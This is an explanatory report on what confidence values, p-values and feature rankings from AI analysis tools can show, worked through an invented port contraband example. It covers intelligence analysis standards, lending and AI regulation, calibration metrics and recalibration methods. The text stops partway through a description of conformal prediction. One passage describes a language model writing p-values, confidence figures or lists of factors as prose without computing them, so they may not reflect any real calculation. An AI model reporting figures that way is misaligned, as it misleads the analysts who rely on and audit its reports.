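# Requiring confidence values, p-values and feature importance from AI analysis tools: what the numbers can and cannot show

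## The three kinds of output and where each number comes from

An AI analysis tool is software that uses a trained model to score cases, answer questions about evidence or run a statistical analysis. Lenders, hospitals, welfare offices and intelligence agencies use these tools, and the people accountable for the decisions often ask for each result to come with a confidence value, a p-value and a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. This request comes from statistics, where a simple model supplies all three in one calculation. With most AI tools, some of these outputs come from the model itself and others need a separate calculation. A language model can also write any of them without calculating anything.

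### Two kinds of tool

A predictive model learns from labelled past cases and outputs a score or estimate for a new case. In an invented example, a port uses a tool to score 10,000 cargo consignments, of which 200 (2%) contain contraband. The tool takes each consignment's features, or input variables, such as declared weight, route, declared value and whether the shipper has used the port before, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Inspectors later open every consignment, so the port can compare each score with what they found. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) mentions the FBI's use of AI to sort and prioritise incoming tips among current intelligence uses, and this looks like roughly the same kind of work.

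The other kind of tool is a language model. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) describes language models as statistical models that learn patterns from vast quantities of text and use them to predict the next word repeatedly. Some answer questions about a set of documents, as the CIA's internal chat-style tool does for open-source intelligence. Others act as AI analysts, which write and run analysis code on a dataset and then report the findings. To test whether first-time shippers carry more contraband, for example, an AI analyst has to choose which consignments to keep, which variables to include, and which model and test to use. The analysis path is the full set of these choices, from dataset to reported result.

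Both kinds are usually opaque, which means that nobody can follow the route from input to output by reading the model's parts. One cause is size. A large model builds its own combinations of the inputs during training, possibly millions of them, and few correspond to anything a customs officer would recognise. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, adds that analysts can check a tool by redoing some of its work if people could do the job themselves, but have nothing to compare with when it finds patterns that no human team could have looked for. Secrecy can also make a model opaque. A vendor may withhold the code of a model that would otherwise be readable, and the Royal Statistical Society notes that the training data of large modern models generally have no public description.

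### What a p-value and a feature importance are

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. The null hypothesis is usually the dull possibility, that there is no difference or no effect. Suppose that 2,000 of the port's 10,000 consignments come from first-time shippers, and that these account for 60 of the 200 contraband finds. If first-time shippers were like everyone else, they would account for about 40. Now scatter the 200 finds at random over the 10,000 consignments, many times. In fewer than one scattering in 1,000 do 60 or more land on first-time shippers, so the p-value is below 0.001. (This is not the probability that first-time shippers are like everyone else, though people often read it that way.)

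A p-value is calculated from data under a null hypothesis that someone has to choose. Nobody can calculate "the p-value" of one consignment's score until the person asking for it names that hypothesis.

Feature importance is a number for how much a feature contributes to a model's output or accuracy, under a stated definition. The definition matters because a feature's contribution to the score of one consignment is a different quantity from its contribution to accuracy over all 10,000, and the two can rank the features differently. Neither quantity establishes whether the feature carries information about contraband. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) points out that Shapley values, a popular measure that divides a prediction among the features, describe one model's output and do not test whether a contribution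 is more than noise. Whether a feature adds information once the others are known depends on the shippers and cargo, not on the model.

### What "confidence" can mean

Confidence is how sure one can be of a result, but the word can refer to certainty about several different things. Some requirements ask for a "confidence parameter", which is not a standard term for anything an analysis tool reports, so a supplier could meet the requirement with at least four different numbers or statements.

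| Meaning | Definition | A sentence that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | The chance, between 0 and 1, that a model assigns to an outcome or to its own answer being right | "The tool gives consignment 4,417 a 0.8 chance of containing contraband." |
| Confidence interval | A range for an unknown quantity, made by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples | "From 400 consignments opened at random, we estimate that 2% contain contraband, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%." |
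| Prediction interval | A range meant to contain the outcome of one new case with a stated frequency | "This container should weigh between 11.2 and 12.9 tonnes; 90% of ranges made this way contain the true weight." |
| Analytic confidence | An analyst's judgement of how well sources and reasoning support an assessment, separate from how likely the event is | "We have low confidence in our assessment that the shipper is a front company, because it rests on one informant." |

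The tool's confidence value and an analyst's confidence in the assessment can differ for the same consignment. The tool may give it 0.8 while the analyst has low confidence, for example because the tool learned from cases at another port with different trade.

Predicted probabilities also differ in calibration and discrimination, which are easily confused. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given 0.8 turn out to be true. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true cases from false ones. A tool that gave each of the 10,000 consignments a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help anyone choose which to open.

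Analytic confidence is the only one that no formula produces. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive that governs written analysis across the US intelligence agencies, bases it on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive has a separate scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%, and it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In ordinary speech, people don't keep the two separate. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a teaching text on intelligence estimates, points out that a fan who is "highly confident" that a team will win the Super Bowl simply means that the team will probably win.

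Intelligence agencies have had trouble distinguishing confidence from probability. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper whose information runs to April 2019, analysts first used confidence levels for estimated numbers, as statisticians did with margins of error. Its example is a 1953 paper on Soviet production figures. Analysts later applied the word to qualitative judgements without defining it clearly, and agencies came to disagree about the criteria for high, moderate and low confidence. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment. The National Intelligence University also doubts that the two scales can vary freely. An analyst who writes that an invasion will "almost certainly" come tomorrow, and then reports low confidence in that judgement, has written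 nonsense. That seems right to me as a limit on the extremes, but the distinction is still valid, since thin evidence can support "probably" but hardly "almost certainly".

One field does use "confidence parameter" as a fixed term, for something else again. In the mathematical theory of learning, as the class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) set it out, the user chooses an accuracy target ε and a confidence parameter δ, and requires that

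Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where err(h) is the error rate of the learned rule h. The parameter δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky training sample makes the learner miss its target. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses it to set how many random examples a learner must check before accepting its i-th guess at a rule: (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2). With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first guess needs about 74. The user fixes δ before training starts, so it carries no information about consignment 4,417. Small values are also the demanding ones. A learning theorist could read a contract that asks for "a confidence parameter of at least 0.95" as permission to fail 95 times in 100.

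### What a regression supplies and an opaque model does not

The three-part demand makes good sense for a fitted regression. Suppose the port's statistician fits a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of contraband, with a single feature x that equals 1 for a first-time shipper and 0 for anyone else:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the predicted probability, and b₀ and b₁ are coefficients that the software estimates from the data. With the invented counts above, b₁ is 0.55, so being a first-time shipper multiplies the odds of contraband by about 1.7. The software also prints a standard error of 0.16, an estimate of how much b₁ would vary from sample to sample. It uses these two figures to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier (about 1.3 to 2.4) and a p-value for the null hypothesis that b₁ is zero (about 0.0004). The size of the coefficient is a rough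 measure of importance.

All of this depends on assumptions that the statistician can list and a critic can challenge. For instance, the calculation treats the consignments as independent, which would be false if one gang sent twenty crates under twenty new names. With more features, the model also assumes that their effects add up on the scale of the equation. The software prints the standard error even when these assumptions are false.

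According to Salem, linear models produce tests and confidence intervals as standard, while neural networks, ensembles and other black-box models typically provide only predictions. Common packages for ensembles of decision trees are a partial exception because they also return a ranking of features. They don't return a p-value for that ranking, so anyone who wants one has to get it some other way.

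### Three origins of a number

**Some numbers are computed inside the model**, such as the score of 0.8 for consignment 4,417. The model combines the features through its learned parameters, and a final step turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The saved model, with its version, and the exact input row together prove this origin, because running that model on that row should return 0.8. A successful rerun shows where the number came from, but not whether it is well calibrated.

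Some numbers come from **a statistical procedure run around the model**. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model's internal workings are hidden. One example is conformal prediction. A speaker at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) described it as an add-on that attaches a set of possible answers to any model's prediction, with the aim that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a consignment, the set might be "contraband", "clean" or both, and a set containing both means the model could not distinguish between them.

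Salem gets a p-value for a feature in a similar spirit. To test whether first-time-shipper status adds anything to the other features, the procedure replaces that column with values drawn from what the other columns would lead one to expect. It then measures how well the model predicts contraband from the altered data. After B repetitions,

p = (1 + number of altered datasets that do at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

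If 12 of 1,000 altered datasets give a result at least as strong as the real one, p is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. This p-value depends on the replacement values being realistic. To prove that a number came from a procedure like this, a supplier needs to keep the code, data, model version, random seed and output of the run.

**Written as text by a language model.** A chat tool that has read the port's files may answer that it is "90% confident" the shipper is a front company. This is a stated confidence, a figure the model writes as part of its answer. Internally, the model computes probabilities for the next word. It produces "90" the same way it produces "shipper", and may not have separately calculated the chance that the claim is true. The Royal Statistical Society says that most tools based on large models have "no natural way to express uncertainty". Stated confidence might still track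 accuracy to some degree, but only a test against known answers can show whether it does.

The same figure can have either of the last two origins. An AI analyst may report "p = 0.0004" because it ran the regression and copied the result, or because a number like that usually follows a sentence like the one it was writing. The finished report looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a complete log of the session's code and output, kept by the software that runs the code. A procedure computed the figure if it appears in the output of a genuine test, but the language model wrote it if it appears only in the prose. The log has to include the code because a one-line program that prints 0.0004 also produces an output. McMahon asks that an intelligence tool cite its source documents so that an analyst can recreate its findings. Similarly, an analyst can recreate a number by rerunning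 the logged code.

Rankings of inputs raise the same problem. When a language model lists three factors behind its answer, it generates the list as text, just as it generated the answer. The list may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what actually influenced the output. A session log cannot show whether it is, because the influence occurred inside the model and not in any code it ran.

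## Why analysts, regulators and standards bodies ask for them

People ask for these outputs mainly so they can decide when to act on a result and when to check it, weigh it against other evidence, find errors, explain a decision to the person it affects, and audit the tool over time. No single output serves all five purposes, and most laws and professional standards require only one or two of confidence values, p-values and feature importance.

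### Which output serves which purpose

A user needs a predicted probability to decide when to act. Suppose that opening a consignment costs the port £400 and that missing a load of contraband costs it £10,000. If p is the probability that a consignment contains contraband, opening it pays when p × £10,000 is more than £400, which is when p is above 0.04. P-values and feature rankings are not used in this calculation. The rule does depend on the probabilities being calibrated. If only 1% of the consignments given a probability just above 0.04 contain contraband, the port spends £400 on each to avoid an expected loss of £100.

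To weigh a result against other evidence, an officer needs a probability and some knowledge of what went into it. The tool's 0.8 for consignment 4,417 means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an informant then names the shipper, and informants name guilty shippers three times as often as innocent ones. Multiplying the odds by three gives 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. But this is valid only if the tip is independent of what the tool already used. If the informant suspected the shipper for being new to the port, and the tool had already counted that, the officer has counted one fact twice. A feature ranking can show the officer that the tool used that fact.

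Feature importance rankings also help people find errors. If a ranking shows that the port's tool relies most on the inspection bay number, the tool has a flaw, because officers choose the bay after they become suspicious. It would do very well on past cases but be useless for new arrivals, which have no bay yet.

A person affected by a decision needs reasons that apply to their own case. A shipper whose goods are held at a port can't do much with a probability, but if told that the recorded weight led to the hold, they can correct it if it's wrong.

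A p-value is most useful for looking at many cases at once, as auditors do. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 30 of 400 innocent consignments from small shippers (7.5%) and 50 of 1,000 from large ones (5%). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this big would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The auditor has grounds to collect more data, but not yet to conclude that the tool treats small shippers worse. When an AI analyst reports a general pattern, such as more contraband among first-time shippers, a p-value can likewise help judge whether chance could explain it.

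### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

Intelligence agencies have the most detailed rules on uncertainty, which they wrote after a failure. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them, and the analysis proved badly flawed. According to the National Intelligence University's account of what followed, Congress passed a 2004 law requiring that agencies' reports be evaluated on how they expressed uncertainty. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, in 2007, required confidence levels but did not define them. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the results, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told writers of the highest-level products to state probability and confidence separately. The 2015 version of the directive made this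 a general rule.

For likelihood, ODNI gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms, which it strongly encourages them not to mix:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
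| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands share their end points, so the tool's 0.8 for consignment 4,417 could be either "likely" or "very likely". If that score is slightly too high or too low, the correct probability falls in only one band, which is a reason to check calibration before translating any score into words.

An analyst who has made that check can use the score as the likelihood, but not as the analytic confidence, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. For example, an analyst can be extremely confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but converting that 50% directly into a confidence level would give low confidence. A report on the consignment therefore needs one sentence for the likelihood and another for the analyst's confidence.

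Directive 203 also requires products to explain what causes the uncertainty and how far a judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify what would change the uncertainty. For the port, that might be the result of opening 200 consignments at random.

Critics of separating confidence from probability include the National Intelligence University, which points out that the same factors matter for both, so neither analysts nor readers can easily say what a confidence level adds. It also notes that analysts appear to choose "moderate" for most products. Its paper lists four options for agencies, without recommending one: better guidance, a more rigorous version of confidence levels, a replacement, or no change. A single model score would solve none of these problems, because it would remove the information about the evidence.

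The directive doesn't explicitly address technology. McMahon, a US government analyst writing in 2024, argued that ODNI should amend it. He tested the idea against two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, on separating information from judgement and on considering alternatives, but not the one on uncertainty. His proposed paragraph would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also proposed a standing working group and a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

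McMahon's wording makes the analyst responsible for the confidence statement, whatever number the tool produces. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how the tool's number should affect that statement. He also notes that disclosing AI use can be difficult in practice, because analysts may not know that software has already sorted or processed their data before it reaches them.

The published text of Directive 203 does not contain his paragraph. A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addresses some of the same issues. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject a tool's recommendations. Agencies must be able to audit their AI, and must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Where relevant, AI tools must allow analysts to comply with Directive 203. These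 provisions do not specify a format for a tool's own statement of uncertainty.

### The UK study and the debate in 2026

British agencies use a similar pair of scales, the Probability Yardstick for likelihood and the Analytical Confidence Rating for the evidence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute to study how AI fits into this system. For the resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including analysts and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials had to respond to outputs from a plausible but fictional classifier.

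The officials scrutinised the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results from models they couldn't interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other sources. Most trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They would use its output to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. Only a minority asked for more technical detail, such as how developers had trained and tested the model. One participant admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they couldn't make a decision.

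The exercise is useful evidence of what senior readers ask for, but not of what improves their decisions. It involved 16 people and a fictional tool, and Hughes and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Officials with technical knowledge also dominated the discussion.

The study recommended standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, with guidance on when to mention AI at all, and layered technical detail, which a later section covers. It also recommended assessing analysts' training needs, giving decision-makers basic training, offering optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formally accrediting AI systems. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models degraded over time, so accreditation would have to be repeated.

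They also propose that analysts condense a model's technical metrics into two measures, accuracy and historic consistency, and then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would inform both the choice of likelihood term and the confidence statement. This adds a fifth meaning of "confidence" to the four in the previous section. The rating also describes the model, not the individual case, so consignments scored 0.8 and 0.3 by the same tool would carry the same rating. It is therefore a reasonable input to analytic confidence, but it cannot replace the probability for each consignment.

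By 2026 agencies were using AI for more than sorting data. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. A report with no human involvement creates a problem for Directive 203, because analytic confidence is an analyst's judgement and no analyst has made one. Someone would have to review the evidence afterwards and take responsibility for the confidence level.

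Practitioners have not agreed on what to require. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, published on the national security site The Cipher Brief, lists the level of confidence that should accompany machine-generated insights among the open questions. An opinion piece on the same site calls for analytic standards to cover the data an AI tool received, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing the model. These records would help someone reconstruct a result, but they don't measure uncertainty. *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts, similarly requires AI-assisted work to be reproducible and auditable and to include a record of where the data came from. It also says that reports should clearly specify confidence levels.

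### Duties in other fields

Comparable rules exist for high-risk AI in general, lending, medicine and criminal justice, but none requires a p-value with each result. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI. In the United States, Regulation B covers lending and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for medical studies of prediction models. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, issued ten requirements for criminal risk scores in 2019.

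| Rule | Confidence | Reasons | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | The system's accuracy and the metrics used | Information to help users interpret outputs and, where applicable, explain them | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Effect before December 2027 uncertain |
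| Regulation B | None | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| TRIPOD+AI | Calibration and discrimination, with confidence intervals for performance | None for single predictions | Voluntary, though journals can require it |
| Partnership on AI | Error bars or a similar measure for predictions | Predictions that users can easily interpret | Voluntary |

These rules probably omit p-values deliberately. They deal with either a single decision or a system's measured performance. For performance, a confidence interval is more informative than a p-value, since nearly any tool on sale can do better than chance and the buyer needs to know how much better.

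According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law amending the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 13 and 15 are among the postponed duties. It is less clear when Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, takes effect. It sits in a different chapter, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But the right exists only where a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems appear to be among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether a borrower could rely on Article 86 today.

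Regulation B has the most demanding rule on giving reasons. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they have a right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a list of plausible reasons written afterwards would not comply.

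The commentary also allows a lender to select the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both assume the lender knows how many points each factor contributed, as with a traditional scorecard. An opaque model has no such points, so the lender must first choose a feature importance measure. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. That duty comes from the statute and regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

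### Whether validation should count for more than explanation

Some researchers think demanding reasons is a mistake, at least when the goal is to make good decisions. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium without fully understanding its mechanism. Patients benefited because the treatments worked, which careful testing can establish. On this view, a buyer should ask how well the tool performed on new cases in the setting where it will be used.

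Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot match it perfectly, because a perfect match would be the model itself. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She recommends using models that people can understand from the start.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, favour rigorous validation over current explanation methods. They point out that a heat map may highlight part of an X-ray without showing what about that area influenced the model. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model relied on whatever the doctor would have noticed. A wrong explanation can therefore increase trust in a wrong answer. Later sections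 cover tests of importance scores and experiments on users that examine this risk.

Requiring explanations may also rule out a more effective tool. If an opaque tool finds 160 of the port's 200 contraband loads and a readable one finds 120 with the same number of inspections, excluding the opaque tool lets 40 more loads through.

Average performance doesn't tell a user which result to doubt. Suppose validation shows that 80% of consignments scored at 0.8 contain contraband. An officer can expect about one in five of them to be clean, but can't tell which ones. Validation results also apply only to cases similar to those in the test.

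*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a dangerous error that testing could have missed. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the rule. They decided against using a more accurate neural network, since they couldn't tell what similar errors it might contain.

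Supporters of validation can answer that a trial of the model in use would have exposed the problem, though it might have harmed patients. The example also supports readable models more than explanations added to opaque ones.

Knowing which result to doubt doesn't necessarily require an explanation either. A prediction set that contains both "contraband" and "clean" identifies a doubtful case without giving a reason, as does a warning that a consignment is unlike anything in the training data. The officials in the CETaS exercise wanted corroboration, which can also test a single result without examining how the model works. Validation combined with a measure of uncertainty for each case therefore looks more useful for deciding what to check than validation combined with a feature ranking.

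A lender owes a refused applicant more than proof that its model is right 95% of the time. If it refused her because it had recorded someone else's default on her file, she needs to know that the default was the reason so that she can find the mistake.

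## Checking a predictive model's probabilities and error ranges

The port's rule of opening every consignment scored above 0.04 saves money only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. A classifier's scores often aren't, even though its final step puts them between 0 and 1 and so makes them look like probabilities. Anyone with the scores and true outcomes for enough past cases can check calibration, even if they can't see how the model works.

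Training can distort the scores. Most classifiers learn by raising the probability they give to the right answer on the training cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that a network that already classifies nearly all of those cases correctly can keep improving on this measure by making its probabilities more extreme, even though its accuracy on new cases doesn't justify the extra certainty.

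Developers can also distort scores knowingly. If only 2% of consignments contain contraband, they may count each contraband case 49 times in training so that the two kinds of consignment carry equal total weight. This multiplies the odds of contraband by about 49, so a consignment with a 2% chance of containing it scores about 0.5. The tool may still rank consignments well, but its scores must be corrected before anyone can use them in a cost calculation.

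### The reliability table and its summaries

The basic check is a reliability table. The port sorts its 10,000 opened consignments into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that contained contraband.

| Average score | Consignments | Contraband expected | Contraband found | Share found | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | 60 | 60% | 25 points |
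| 0.20 | 400 | 80 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9,500 | 95 | 60 | 0.6% | 0.4 points |

The model's probabilities are right in the middle band and nearly right in the bottom band, but much too high in the top band. Chance doesn't explain the gap in the top band, since 60 finds in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. Consignment 4,417 scored 0.8, which puts it in the top band, so its chance of containing contraband is closer to 0.6. The informant's tip would then raise that chance to about 0.82, not 0.92.

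Whether this matters depends on the decision. At £400 an inspection, the port should open the top band either way. But suppose a full unloading costs £7,000 and a missed load still costs £10,000. Unloading is then worth the cost only if the probability is above 0.7. The port would unload all 100 consignments because their scores are above that threshold, and would lose an average of £1,000 on each.

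Suppliers usually condense the table into one figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |share foundₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in band k and n is the total. For the port this gives 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.0037, or about 0.006. A supplier could truthfully advertise a calibration error of 0.6% for a tool that overstates its most important scores by 25 points, because 95% of consignments are in the bottom band. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band. For the port it is 0.25, which is much closer to the error an inspector would see. The full table, with the number of cases in each band, is better than either summary.

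ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bands. If the predicted probabilities are ten points too high for half the cases in a band and ten points too low for the other half, the errors cancel and the band adds nothing to ECE.

A low ECE doesn't show that a tool is useful, either. The useless constant score of 0.02 from the first section has an ECE of zero. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers, and a baseline that always predicted the overall rate had the best average rank on one calibration-error measure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models' stated confidence, which the next section covers.

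The Brier score is harder to satisfy with a constant. It is the average squared difference between each predicted probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for contraband and 0 for clean:

Brier score = (1 / n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. If every consignment's predicted probability equals its band's average, the port's tool scores 0.0154 and a constant prediction of 0.02 scores 0.0196. The tool does better despite its worse calibration because it separates contraband from clean cargo. Replacing its probabilities with the share of contraband found in each band would improve its score slightly, to 0.0148.

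Brier scores from different places aren't comparable, though. At a port with almost no contraband, a useless tool would get a tiny Brier score, so the score should be reported alongside that of a constant baseline on the same data. Many suppliers quote the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a random contraband load scores higher than a random clean one. The port's tool has an AUC of about 0.84, against 0.5 for the constant baseline. AUC measures only discrimination, so doubling or halving every score would leave it unchanged.

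### Recalibration and the data it needs

Recalibration leaves the model alone and learns a correction from its scores to better probabilities. Temperature scaling uses a single number for this. It converts each score p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a temperature T and converts back:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score towards 0 or 1. The analyst picks the temperature that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability.

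A single temperature can't fix every pattern of errors. A temperature of about 4.3 would lower the port's top band from 0.85 to 0.60, but it would also raise the bottom band from 0.01 to about 0.25, which implies some 2,400 loads of contraband that don't exist. The temperature that best fits all 10,000 cases is about 0.94, which moves the top band in the wrong direction, to 0.86, because the 9,500 low-scoring cases dominate the fit. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down. It lowers the top band to about 0.74, but it also lowers the middle band, which was already correct, from 0.20 to 0.13.

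Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits probabilities as close as possible to the outcomes, provided they never fall as the score rises. If contraband turns up less often in cases scored 0.30 than in cases scored 0.20, it gives both groups the same probability. For the port it would return 0.006, 0.20 and 0.60, the shares of cases found to contain contraband.

All these methods need labelled cases that the developers did not use to train the model, since scores on training cases look better than they should. Guo and colleagues assume that these cases come from the same source as the cases the tool will be used on. The number of rare outcomes matters more than the total number of cases. A set of 1,000 consignments would contain about 20 loads of contraband and perhaps ten consignments in the top band. If six of those ten contained contraband, that would be compatible with a true rate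 anywhere from about 31% to 83%, which is too wide a range to correct a score of 0.85.

Flexible methods need more data than simple ones. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared three corrections of increasing flexibility. All three did about equally well with few cases, and the most flexible did better than the others only when there were more. The port also needs another set of cases to test the result, because isotonic regression is almost guaranteed to match the data it learned from.

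### What recent studies found

A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern for neural networks. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated, but the larger networks tested in 2017 were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10%. On one image task, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.3%. People still cite the paper as evidence that modern networks are overconfident, though the networks it tested are now nine years old.

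*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of both models to about 0.02. The pattern differed on four medical datasets, where the type of network mattered more than its age. A buyer therefore can't tell from a model's age or accuracy whether its probabilities are too high or too low.

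For tables of features like the port's, the benefit is much less certain. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. With older kinds of model on two-way questions, such as contraband or clean, no method consistently beat leaving the scores alone. With newer models, three methods that fit smooth curves helped more reliably. Methods that sort scores into bins often lowered ECE but made the Brier score worse. Berta and colleagues argue that any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration, since a correction applied to the scores alone can't improve how well they separate cases. Comparing the Brier score before and after a correction is therefore a fair way to test it.

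Manokhin and Grønhaug likewise found that Platt scaling improved log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors, in only about half of cases. Isotonic regression made log-loss slightly worse on average, and corrections of any kind rarely helped several of the strongest models. They recommend starting with two less familiar methods, beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction.

Other results favour isotonic regression. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about phone customers who cancel, ranks it best for four of five models. In that audit, temperature scaling failed on tree models whose developers had given extra weight to the rare outcome. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also finds that isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods tested. These studies use different models, amounts of data and measures of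 success, so they don't show that one method is always best. It is sensible to compare no correction, a smooth correction and isotonic regression on cases that were not used to train the model or fit the corrections, and keep whichever has the lowest Brier score.

Even perfect recalibration cannot separate cases that have the same score. Suppose 50 of the port's top 100 consignments came by one route and 45 of them contained contraband, while the other 50 came by another route and only 15 did. If all 100 had the same original score, recalibration would give them all 0.60, which is right for the band as a whole but wrong for both routes, whose rates are 90% and 30%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* concludes that further effort should go into reducing the losses that recalibration cannot remove, for example by combining or retraining models.

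### Prediction intervals from held-out errors

A tool that predicts a quantity, such as a container's weight, needs an error range instead of a probability. Split conformal prediction, the most common form of the add-on that the first section described, can put one around any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the general method. For a 90% range, the port would proceed as follows:

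1. Set aside 99 containers that played no part in training, and weigh them.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each one, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85 tonnes.
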